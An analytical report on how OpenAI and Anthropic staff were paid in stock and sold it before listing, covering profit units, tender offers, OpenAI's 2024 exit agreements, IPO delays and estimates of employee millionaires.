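Until October 2025, OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit, gave employees profit participation units instead of ordinary shares. These units gave them a claim on future profits. Employees could sell the units, and later shares, mainly through sales that OpenAI arranged. They have sold roughly $16 billion this way since late 2024, and they still depend on such sales because OpenAI has postponed its IPO until 2027.

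### What was a profit participation unit?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, which it called a "capped-profit" company, to raise money from investors and offer staff something like start-up stock. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit, according to OpenAI's announcement, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

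Staff received profit participation units instead of options or RSUs, as Sherwood News explained. Each unit entitled its holder to a share of the subsidiary's future profits. OpenAI was losing money, so in practice employees gained only by selling units to investors who expected profits later. Those investors paid more each time OpenAI raised money at a higher valuation, so Sacra's *Fundraising Fuels OpenAI Employee Upside* tied employees' pay to chief executive Sam Altman's fundraising.

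Accounts of the cap on employees' units disagree. A common description put the cap at ten times the units' value when granted, so $2 million of units could become at most $20 million. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* gives 100 times for the earliest employees. Both may be right, because OpenAI lowered the cap for later investors and may have done the same for later recruits. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, traces how OpenAI negotiated investors' caps but leaves open how employees' equity worked.

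A tenfold cap would have started to matter by 2025. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $27 billion in an early staff sale to $500 billion in October 2025, more than 18 times as much. Even after dilution from newly issued units, someone who received units at the lower valuation would probably have reached the cap. Investors had little reason to pay full price for such units unless they expected OpenAI to remove the cap, and OpenAI had said in May 2025 that it planned to give everyone ordinary stock.

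On 28 October 2025, the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. Units became shares with no cap on their value. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, which left 47% for other investors and for current and former employees. The change favoured staff whose units were near the cap, since any further gains would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit.

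### How much stock did employees receive?

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to financial projections that The Wall Street Journal obtained and Quartz reported. That was several times what Google's and Facebook's parent companies disclosed before their IPOs. Assuming about 4,000 employees, as earlier, the total was around $6 billion. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee received, because very large grants to a few researchers can raise it a lot.

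In December 2025 OpenAI also let new recruits start earning stock sooner, by dropping the rule that nothing vests in an employee's first year. Under the old rule, someone who left after 11 months got no stock. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, attributed the change to competition for scarce engineers. But employees cannot always sell their vested stock, and OpenAI's share sales have had a separate waiting period.

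### What did the share sales pay?

The table lists the sales that news reports describe. A dash marks a detail missing from the reports named below.

| Sale | Valuation | Total sold | Limit per person | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $27 billion | – | – | – |
| Early 2024 | $86 billion | – | – | – |
| Late 2024 | $157 billion | about $1.5 billion | $10 million for current staff; at least $2 million assured for former staff | two years |
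| Mid-2025 | $300 billion | $1 billion | – | – |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | probably above $10 million | two years |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | about $7 billion | – | – |

The 2023 sale rewarded employees who had joined before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. Victor and Woo reported in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* that investors bought these employees' profit units after months of negotiation.

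The next sale was almost complete in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, by Clark, Holmes and Victor, reported that the deal was now in doubt. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board resigned. They had a financial reason to want Altman back, though many may have made the threat out of loyalty or because they thought the board had acted badly. Altman returned within days, and the sale closed by February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

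Goldman (2024) reported that about 400 current and former employees could sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank in late 2024, at $210 a share. SoftBank was willing to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock, an average of about $4 million per person. It bought another $1 billion of staff shares the following year at a valuation of $300 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI first planned to let staff sell about $6 billion of stock in the October 2025 sale, then raised the maximum to $10.3 billion. Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation* named five buyers, including SoftBank and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. Staff sold only $6.6 billion, about two thirds of the maximum (Newsio, 2025). Some eligible employees evidently preferred to wait for a higher price.

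AFP reported that more than 600 people had sold nearly $7 billion in shares by the end of 2025. That figure probably covers this sale alone, since sales from late 2024 onwards came to about $9 billion. If so, OpenAI must have raised the $10 million limit, because the sellers averaged about $11 million each.

News reports confirm only one sale this year, in August 2026. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that OpenAI bought the shares itself instead of bringing in investors. This sale and those of late 2024 and 2025 total about $16 billion. In *IPO前再套现*, 李 puts three of these sales at more than $15 billion, excluding SoftBank's 2025 purchase.

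Employees who sold in August may regret the price, which OpenAI based on the valuation from its March funding round. By late September, it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion from new investors. It later settled for $1.25 trillion and had received $11 billion from investors at that valuation by 6 November. At the November price, the shares that staff sold for $7 billion would have been worth about $10.3 billion. Because OpenAI itself bought the shares, the difference went to the remaining shareholders. Their gains are still only on paper, however, while the sellers received cash.

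### The 2024 exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that employees who left OpenAI could lose stock they had already earned. Their contracts required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or the company could cancel their vested units. Besides the promise not to sue that an employee might reasonably expect, OpenAI's document barred them from ever criticising the company and from telling anyone that the agreement existed.

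OpenAI had a second form of leverage because it decided who could take part in share sales. Its terms put everyone who left at risk of being excluded, whereas SpaceX had a similar power mainly over people it accused of misconduct or breaking its policies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. He expected to lose units worth about $1.7 million, which he said made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. Others signed, including Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left a year earlier and spoke publicly about his agreement only after OpenAI released him from it.

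The day after Piper's first article, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that contained similar powers and carried his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but one lawyer was not solely responsible for the terms. Other executives had signed exit letters that warned departing staff about their units.

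Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. In June it said it would treat current and former employees alike in share sales. In some earlier sales, former staff could sell only $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current staff. The terms still seem to have differed somewhat in the late 2024 sale. Goldman reported that current employees could sell up to $10 million, while former ones were assured of being able to sell only $2 million.

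OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's units. That may well be true, but the clause could still have done harm, because the threat alone could keep former employees quiet. Kokotajlo's case came to light because he was willing to give up most of his savings. A former employee who wasn't willing to do that would have had to keep quiet about both the agreement and the company.

### Does owning stock keep employees quiet about AI risks?

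In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, argued that the problem went beyond one clause. In an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they said that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that staff were among the few people who could hold them to account. They asked companies not to interfere with anyone's vested stock as punishment for criticism about risks. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

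Even without a gagging clause, stock can discourage criticism in at least two ways. An employee who resigns in protest gives up any unvested stock, which can be worth a great deal at an average of $1.5 million a year. An employee who persuades the public or regulators that OpenAI is dangerous may lower the value of her shares. Someone with most of her wealth in OpenAI may also find it easier to believe that its work is safe, although nobody can measure how often this happens.

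Many people have spoken out anyway. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In July 2026 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic jointly urged the US government to control the pace of AI development, according to Wallstreetcn, the Chinese news site that published 李's article. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic over safety concerns. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*.

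These cases show that some people speak out despite holding stock, but others may have stayed silent and left no public record. The best evidence that stock discourages speech comes from before the reversal, when former staff stopped speaking out after signing agreements that protected their units. The remaining deterrent is the ordinary interest that any shareholder has in a company's success, which is probably weaker. Cash from share sales may partly offset it, because an employee who already has several million dollars can better afford to resign.

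OpenAI still has more control over how its shareholders sell than a listed company would. Until it goes public and any lock-up ends, former employees can sell mainly in sales whose rules OpenAI sets, and they have to trust it to keep the promises it made in 2024. After that, they can sell through a broker without OpenAI's permission.

### Why did OpenAI postpone its listing?

Rolfes's *OpenAI* (2026), an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook, reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had favoured a 2027 listing since at least October 2025. She cited the size of the company's spending commitments and the burden of reporting as a public company. Altman wanted to list as early as September 2026, at a valuation of $1 trillion. OpenAI's confidential filing on 8 June let it prepare for an IPO without publishing its accounts or committing to a date. Two days later, PYMNTS's *OpenAI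 CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'* (2026) reported Altman's message to employees.

The plan changed that same month. SpaceX's shares fell about a third from their peak by late June, and OpenAI's advisers reportedly gave its management a choice between listing in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion and waiting until 2027. Altman refused to lower the target. In August Friar told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. She played down the listing as "another fundraise", according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. She added that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility.

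In September, Altman gave a different reason, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and he ruled out 2026. Safety concerns may have strengthened the case for waiting, but they can't explain why OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in June, before Coxon's resignation and the alarm that followed. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* that by October, Altman was saying he wanted to "get our feet under us" before an IPO.

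Rolfes thought that price mattered most. He argued that a company confident of a $1 trillion valuation would have listed, so the delay suggested that investors would not pay that much. A prospectus published in the autumn would also have let investors compare OpenAI's 2025 operating loss of about $21 billion with Anthropic's first operating profit. OpenAI could wait because it had plenty of cash, and its planned staff sale would ease the pressure from employees that often pushes companies to list.

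Investors have since bought into OpenAI at a valuation above $1 trillion, but less readily than it hoped. OpenAI sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), then cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion after some investors objected. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, described the round as a bridge to a listing. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that the first $11 billion arrived on 6 November, with up to $9 billion more expected. By 2 December OpenAI had extended the round because it had not raised the rest, according to Pritchard (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*. Rolfes was wrong if he meant that nobody would invest at a $1 trillion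 valuation, but he may have been right that too few investors would do so to support a very large IPO.

### What does the wait mean for employees?

An employee who missed the August tender offer, or sold only part of her stake in it, may have to wait a long time to sell her remaining shares. If OpenAI listed in June 2027 with a six-month lock-up, she could not sell on the stock market until December 2027, 16 months after the tender offer. That date is uncertain. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company would be ready to list in 2027, but *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also raising money in case the listing slipped.

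OpenAI could hold another tender offer in the meantime, and it has good reason to. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-market data company Caplight, said that many of its employees had held fully vested stock for some time, which puts pressure on a company to let them sell (金融界, *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, 2026). The headline summary of Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) called tender offers "just a release valve".

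OpenAI sets the terms of these sales, including how much they release. In August it was also the buyer, which gave it an interest in a low price. It knew more about its finances than most of the people selling to it.

Employees who keep their stock could still come out ahead. An employee with $2 million of stock at the August price would have about $2.9 million at the November price. If OpenAI then listed 30% below the November price, she would have about $2.1 million, only slightly more than the cash she could have taken in August, and she would still face the lock-up.

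## How did Anthropic staff earn and sell stock before the listing?

Anthropic's staff hold mostly stock options from the company's early years and restricted stock units (RSUs) that have yet to vest. Before the listing, the company let them sell shares twice, in a small buyback in 2025 and a much larger sale to outside investors in early 2026. Many employees chose not to sell in 2026, and the shares they kept were worth more than three times the sale price at the IPO.

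Anthropic split its stock ten for one on 17 September 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). Prices and share numbers below reflect the split unless stated otherwise.

### What staff held at the listing

Anthropic's final prospectus lists 1.77 billion outstanding options, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.03 billion RSUs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At the IPO price of $83, the options were worth about $142 billion after subtracting the exercise price, and the RSUs were worth $85 billion. Together they make up about 16% of fully diluted shares. The equivalent awards at SpaceX, excluding Elon Musk's options, were worth about $30 billion at its IPO price.

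Cameron used an earlier, amended version of the prospectus and put non-option awards at more than 1.1 billion shares. The difference may be RSUs that vested before the final count, or some other kind of award.

None of the 1.03 billion RSUs had met their service condition by 19 November, so more than a third of the $227 billion depended on people staying at the company. Many of the options have probably vested, because their low exercise price suggests they were granted early. On the common four-year schedule, options granted in November 2024 would be half vested at the listing, and those granted before November 2022 would be fully vested.

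The prospectus gives the total awards but not how Anthropic divided them among its employees. The widely quoted average of $44 million comes from dividing the total evenly among 5,300 employees. It doesn't subtract the exercise cost or tax, or account for any awards that former staff still hold. The totals also leave out shares that employees already owned. Anthropic said on the cover of its first public filing that it would also issue Class E stock to employees other than the founders, but this stock carries only limited votes and no economic rights.

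### Why is the exercise price so low?

Anthropic granted most of its options when it was worth a small fraction of its IPO valuation. The table shows the company's valuation, share price and headcount.

| Date | Valuation | Investors' price per present-day share | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $4 billion | at least $0.36 (estimate) | 85 in January, 300 late in the year |
| January 2024 | $18.1 billion | at least $1.65 (estimate) | – |
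| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $5.61 | more than 800 by May |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $12 to $17 (estimate) | – |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | about $25 (estimate) | about 2,300 in January |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $58.90 | – |
| November 2026 (IPO) | about $1.5 trillion | $83.00 | 5,300 in September |

The two earliest valuations come from Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), the September 2025 and February 2026 valuations from Dataconomy, and the May 2026 valuation from Fortune (2026). The 2025 share price, which was $56.09 before the split, comes from McKay's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*. The May 2026 price comes from Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. The 2023 headcounts come from The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*, and the January 2026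 headcount is the rough estimate derived earlier from Andrew Benson's breakdown of hiring dates.

Each estimated price is a valuation divided by an estimated number of shares. The March 2025 price implies about 11 billion shares. Anthropic presumably had fewer before then, so dividing the earlier valuations by 11 billion gives a minimum price. The May 2026 price implies 16.4 billion shares. Subtracting the 1.1 billion that Anthropic sold in that round leaves 15.3 billion, which puts the February price at about $25. For September 2025, the two share counts give the ends of the price range.

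The average is low mostly because of timing, but also because employees' options are for common stock, which appraisers usually value below the preferred stock that investors buy in a private company. Early grants also dominate the average, which is taken over all the options, because they contain more options for the same money. A grant covering $1 million of stock contains a million options when shares are valued at $1, but only 40,000 when they are valued at $25.

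At most 29% of Anthropic's outstanding options can have an exercise price of $10 or more, because a larger share would push the average above $2.91 even if all the others were free. Investors were paying more than $10 a share by the September 2025 round, so most of the options were probably granted before then. Benson estimates that Anthropic hired about 3,000 people in 2026. If it had paid them mainly in options, the average would almost certainly be much higher, which suggests that it moved to RSUs as it grew more valuable, as SpaceX did.

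### How much did the hiring date matter?

Three hypothetical engineers each received stock worth $1 million at the price used for the grant. The first joined in November 2024 and received options at the average exercise price of $2.91. The second joined in March 2026 and the third in June 2026, and both received RSUs valued at the prices investors had most recently paid. All three have the common four-year schedule, under which nothing vests in the first year. Figures are before tax.

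| Joined | Award | Worth at $83 | Vested at the listing | Worth at $41.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 343,643 options at $2.91 | $27.5 million | $13.8 million | $13.3 million |
| March 2026 | 40,000 RSUs, granted at $25 | $3.3 million | $0 | $1.7 million |
| June 2026 | 16,978 RSUs, granted at $58.90 | $1.4 million | $0 | $0.7 million |

The engineer who joined in 2024 has almost 20 times as much as the one who joined in June 2026, although their grants started with the same face value. The two 2026 recruits were hired three months apart, and one has more than twice as much as the other. If the share price halved, the June recruit would have less than the $1 million she was promised, while the 2024 recruit would still have more than $13 million.

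The 2024 recruit did take a bigger risk, since her options would have been worth nothing if the share price had not risen.

Actual grants in 2026 were probably well above $1 million. Benson's estimate for that year's recruits comes to between $7.5 million and $15 million each when scaled down from a $2 trillion valuation to the IPO valuation. If Anthropic gave later recruits larger grants to make up for the higher share price, the gap between early and late recruits would be narrower than in the table.

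### The two share sales

| | 2025 buyback | 2026 sale |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | planned in February, closed by early April |
| Valuation | $61.5 billion | $350 billion |
| Price per present-day share | $5.61 | about $25 (estimate) |
| Buyer | Anthropic | outside investors |
| Who could sell | current and former staff with at least two years' service | current and former staff with at least one year's service |
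| Limit per person | 20% of their shares, up to $2 million | – |
| Amount | several hundred million dollars expected | $5 billion to $6 billion planned; less sold |

The terms of the buyback come from The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Wilson gives its valuation as $58 billion, which probably excludes investors' new money.

The two-year rule kept the buyback small. Current staff qualified only if they had joined by May 2023, and Anthropic still had only about 300 employees late that year. If 200 people had each sold the $2 million maximum, the total would have been $400 million, which fits the reported size.

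An employee who sold $2 million of stock in the buyback gave up about 357,000 shares, worth $29.6 million at the IPO price. But the 20% limit meant she must have kept at least $8 million of stock, which would have been worth about $118 million at the IPO, before tax and any exercise costs. No one who took part could have missed all the later gains by selling in the buyback.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported the plan for the second sale on 4 February, while Anthropic was still negotiating a funding round. The round closed on 12 February at a valuation of $380 billion, which includes the new money. The $350 billion figure excludes that money, so both valuations correspond to the same share price and sellers did not lose out because of the lower figure.

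Employees could take part this time after one year's service, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. Benson estimates that about 940 of Anthropic's current staff had joined by the end of 2024. If around 1,000 people qualified, investors had lined up enough money to buy about $6 million of stock from each.

Staff sold less than that. Wilson relayed a June estimate that employees and early investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had together sold $14 billion of shares in five years, including more than $9 billion by OpenAI's employees. That leaves less than $5 billion for both of Anthropic's sales. OpenAI's staff have sold about $16 billion since late 2024, so Anthropic's employees reached their listing with far more of their wealth still in stock.

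### Why did so many keep their shares?

SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026) attributed the low participation to Anthropic's fast revenue growth and the expected IPO. Both reasons soon looked sound. Within days of the sale closing, Anthropic disclosed that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025 (Smalera, 2026, *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T*). A week later, Bloomberg reported that investors were offering to invest at a valuation of $800 billion. Employees may have known better than the outsiders bidding for their shares how fast sales were growing.

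Smalera writes for Augment, which sells access to private shares and so benefits when readers think a company's official price is too low. But the next funding round supported his view. In late May investors paid $58.90 a share, well over twice the price in the staff sale.

By July, trades between private investors implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion, though almost no holders were willing to sell (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*). A price based on so few trades is weak evidence of what a large block of stock would fetch, but the report suggests that holders were still reluctant to sell after the spring.

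An employee who kept $1 million of stock instead of selling it in the 2026 sale had about $3.3 million at the IPO price. Her stake grew less than the company's valuation because Anthropic had issued new shares. She could sell at most 10% of her stock on the first trading day, so most of her $2.3 million gain was unrealized. But the shares would have to fall about 70% from the IPO price before she did worse than a colleague who sold and kept the cash. As at SpaceX, selling part of a stake was still a reasonable way to reduce risk at the time.

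### Does Anthropic pay for talent or for commitment?

Anthropic says it wants staff who care about its mission, which it describes as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It also pays very high salaries, advertising base pay of $350,000 to $850,000, before stock, for senior engineers at the "staff software engineer" grade (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Anthropic told investors in its October filing that competition for qualified employees was "exceptionally intense".

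Chief executive Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that such large sums make it harder to keep people committed to the mission. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, reports that the company has increasingly tried to hire people motivated by the work rather than the money. In culture interviews, it reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result.

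It makes sense to ask future shareholders this question, because a decision to stop developing a dangerous model could cost employees most of their wealth, and if they resisted, the company would find the decision harder to carry out. But an interview answer is a weak test of motives. Some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get hired, and they can easily guess what the interviewer hopes to hear. One candidate wrote on the anonymous workplace site Blind that they had admitted being unhappy at the idea of the stock going to zero.

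Employees' behaviour in the 2026 sale also does not show whether they were motivated by the mission or by money. An employee might have kept her shares out of loyalty to Anthropic's mission or because she expected the price to rise. High salaries and large stock grants attract both kinds of people, and the company may not learn which it has hired until staff can sell freely or a safety decision threatens the share price.

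## How many employees have become millionaires so far?

About 9,500 people had at least $1 million of SpaceX or Anthropic stock when the companies listed, according to estimates by the investment platform Hill.com. Sacra's January estimate was more than 16,000 for all three companies. For both estimates to be right, about 6,500 people would need to have that much OpenAI stock, which is possible only if OpenAI's staff has grown a lot since January or many former employees still hold stock.

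| Hill.com's estimates | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| At least $1 million | more than 4,400 | about 5,100 |
| At least $10 million | – | about 2,800 |
| At least $100 million | about 400 | about 600 |
| People counted | current and former staff | apparently current staff only |
| Workforce | 22,000 | 5,300 |

A US prospectus gives the holdings of directors, top executives and the largest shareholders, but not those of ordinary employees. Hill.com therefore had to estimate how each company had divided its stock, and most news reports repeated its totals without explaining how it made the estimates. Hill.com also sells investments in private companies, so it benefits from public interest in the fortunes made from them. This is a good reason to check its counts against the companies' filings, though the counts may still be right.

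### SpaceX

Andrew Benson, Hill.com's founder, posted the SpaceX analysis on X in June. People Matters' headline is *SpaceX IPO creates 4,400 millionaires and nearly 400 centi-millionaires*, while NCEO gives "more than 4,000" millionaires and "400-plus" centi-millionaires. These differences are minor for an estimate of this kind.

The 4,400 millionaires in Hill.com's count equal 20% of SpaceX's workforce, but some of them have left the company, so fewer than one in five current employees are millionaires. *Millionaires and Billionaires Are Blooming Like Red Roses* (Murdock, 2026), a newspaper-style opinion column, reports that one former engineer, J. Andre Lavoie, has shares worth $28 million.

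These reports also leave out the share price that Hill.com used, which affects whether people with close to $1 million are counted as millionaires. Juan Hernandez, the former welder, had just over $1 million on the first day of trading but under $1 million at the IPO price. SpaceX's shares have since fallen, which will have taken some people back below $1 million.

If 400 people have at least $100 million each, as Hill.com counts, together they have at least $40 billion. All the options and RSUs outstanding at the listing, apart from Elon Musk's, were worth only about $30 billion, so Hill.com must have included shares that people already owned outright. Including them is right, but it required guessing who had kept their shares through years of tender offers. The count is at least possible, because $40 billion is only about 2.3% of SpaceX's valuation at the IPO.

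### Anthropic

Two articles give different Anthropic counts for people with $100 million or more. On the morning of the listing, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) cited CNBC's figure of "at least 400". Four days later, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) cited Hill.com's exact count of 598, excluding the founders. The figures are compatible because CNBC's is a minimum. The first-day rise in the share price does not explain the difference, since Hill.com used the IPO price of $83.

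The other disagreement is over how many staff have $1 million. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) gives about 5,100, or 96% of the workforce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) gives 5,300, the company's entire headcount at the end of September. EconoTimes probably changed Cameron's "nearly every worker" to every worker. The lower figure is more believable, because a company that hires this fast always has some recent recruits with small grants.

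Hill.com's numbers changed a lot during the year. Murdock's August column gives a projection made when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion.

| Value of stock | Summer projection | November estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million or more, excluding founders | 50 | 598 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1,200 | about 2,200 |
| $1 million to $10 million | 3,000 | about 2,300 |
| Total | 4,250 (4,257 with the seven founders) | about 5,100 |

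The total rose by a fifth, but the number of centimillionaires rose twelvefold. The share price can't explain that increase. It rose 41% between the May funding round and the IPO, so only people who already had more than $71 million in May would have passed $100 million. Almost half of the 1,200 people in the middle group would have needed to have that much in May.

Hill.com more likely underestimated how much stock the staff had. If the 50 centimillionaires in its projection had an average of $250 million each, the 1,200 people below them $30 million, and the other 3,000 people $4 million, they would have had about $60 billion in total. The awards in Anthropic's final prospectus would have been worth about $160 billion at the May price. Hill.com made its projection in the summer, before Anthropic first published a prospectus in late October.

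The November estimate deserves more trust for that reason. It also fits Benson's breakdown of Anthropic's staff by hiring date, in which about 940 had joined by the end of 2024. If all 598 centimillionaires came from that group, they would make up nearly two thirds of it. But both estimates come from the same firm, so their agreement only weakly supports either one.

### Does the Anthropic total add up?

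News reports put the value of employees' stock at about $232 billion. Cameron's rounded figures from the company's filings give a similar answer:

- 1.8 billion options, each with a gain of $80.09 ($83 minus the average exercise price of $2.91), are worth about $144 billion.
- 1.1 billion other awards at $83 each are worth about $91 billion.
- Together they are worth about $235 billion.

The close match is partly luck. EconoTimes multiplied all the options and RSUs in the final prospectus by $83 to get $232.5 billion, but didn't subtract the roughly $5 billion that employees must pay to exercise their options, which would leave about $227 billion. Cameron's rounding adds about $8 billion, which roughly cancels out the exercise cost.

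The headline of Fore's later article gave a much larger figure, saying that staff had gained $430 billion "overnight". But the article gives about $433 billion as the combined wealth of the employees and the seven founders at the first day's closing price of $97.17. Each founder had about $19.9 billion at the IPO price, so the seven had about $163 billion at the close. The employees' awards account for about $267 billion of the total.

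The first day's rise in the share price from $83 to $97.17 added about $40 billion to the employees' awards, and most of the rest of their value had built up while Anthropic was private, so "overnight" is also wrong. Fore adds that the total fell to around $350 billion when the shares dropped to about $88, but the same holdings would have been worth about $392 billion at that price.

### Why did reports of the closing valuation differ by $500 billion?

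Four reports gave different valuations for Anthropic at the same first-day closing price. Cameron reported $1.27 trillion, which Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, rounded up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gave about $1.75 trillion, and IANS gave just under $1.8 trillion.

The higher figures are consistent with the IPO valuation. The IPO price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, and the shares then rose 17%, which puts the company's value at about $1.76 trillion. The lower figures would mean that Anthropic lost value on a day when its shares rose.

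The lower figures imply a count of about 13 billion shares instead of the fully diluted 18 billion. Employees' options and RSUs make up 2.8 billion of the 5 billion difference. The other 2.2 billion may be Class N shares, non-voting shares that Anthropic says are held mainly by "strategic business partners". Multiplying the price by the voting Class A shares alone could give about $1.27 trillion, though none of the reports confirms this.

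Cameron writes that the valuation "briefly" passed $2 trillion before it "cooled to" $1.27 trillion, which would be a fall of more than a third. The shares fell only 16% from a high of $115.10, so Cameron seems to have mixed the two counts in one sentence.

The number of shares a journalist uses to value the whole company doesn't affect the count of millionaires, because an employee's stake is worth the number of shares she owns multiplied by the share price.

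### What does a typical Anthropic employee have?

A typical employee has far less than the widely reported average of $44 million, mainly because a few hundred people have very large stakes.

Hill.com counts about 2,800 people at Anthropic with at least $10 million. The median employee ranks 2,650th by wealth, so the median stake is only slightly above $10 million. A smooth curve fitted to Hill.com's three counts puts it at about $11 million, a quarter of the average.

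The table shows one way of dividing the stock that fits both Hill.com's counts and the $227 billion total. The average stakes are assumptions.

| Value of stock | Employees | Assumed average | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million or more | 598 | $250 million | $150 billion |
| $10 million to $100 million | about 2,200 | $30 million | $66 billion |
| $1 million to $10 million | about 2,300 | $4 million | $9 billion |
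| Less than $1 million | about 200 | $0.5 million | $0.1 billion |

On these assumptions, 11% of the staff have two thirds of the wealth. The 2,500 people at the bottom, almost half the company, have about 4%.

Subtracting exercise costs lowers the average slightly, to $42.9 million, but leaving out unvested RSUs lowers it to about $27 million. Allowing for awards held by former staff would lower it further, while adding the shares employees already owned and the cash from shares they had sold would raise it.

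The founders may hold some of the options too, since the headline of Gerut (2026), *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, continues "down to the last stock option". If the total includes the founders' options, other employees hold less than that total.

Benson estimates that about 3,000 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees joined in 2026, so the median employee is probably one of them. If Anthropic paid that employee in RSUs, they have about $11 million on paper, but none of it has vested.

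### Could OpenAI bring the total to 16,000?

To reach Sacra's figure, more than 6,500 current and former OpenAI employees would need at least $1 million each.

The table shows what proportion of OpenAI's staff that would be, for three possible staff sizes. The smallest, 4,000, is the size assumed earlier for January.

| Current staff | No former staff with stock | 25 per 100 current staff | 50 per 100 current staff |
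|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 6,000 | impossible | 87% | 72% |
| 8,000 | 81% | 65% | 54% |

A high proportion of the people with OpenAI stock could plausibly be millionaires. The company's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 alone, although large grants to a few researchers raise that average. If 90% of the people with stock were millionaires, OpenAI would need about 7,200 people with stock.

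Former employees probably can't fill much of the gap. OpenAI had about 770 staff in November 2023, so few people could have left with stock from its early years. Rapid hiring could fill more of it. Anthropic hired about 3,000 people in 2026, and OpenAI may hire a similar number before it lists in 2027. But new recruits would need large grants to have $1 million by then, and the share price couldn't fall much.

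Hill.com seems to expect about 3,300 millionaires at OpenAI. That is what remains of its June estimate of roughly 12,000 across the three companies after subtracting 4,400 for SpaceX and 4,257 for Anthropic, assuming its Anthropic projection was the same in June as in August. Adding them would raise the current count to about 12,800, compared with about 13,100 if 90% of a 4,000-person OpenAI staff qualified.

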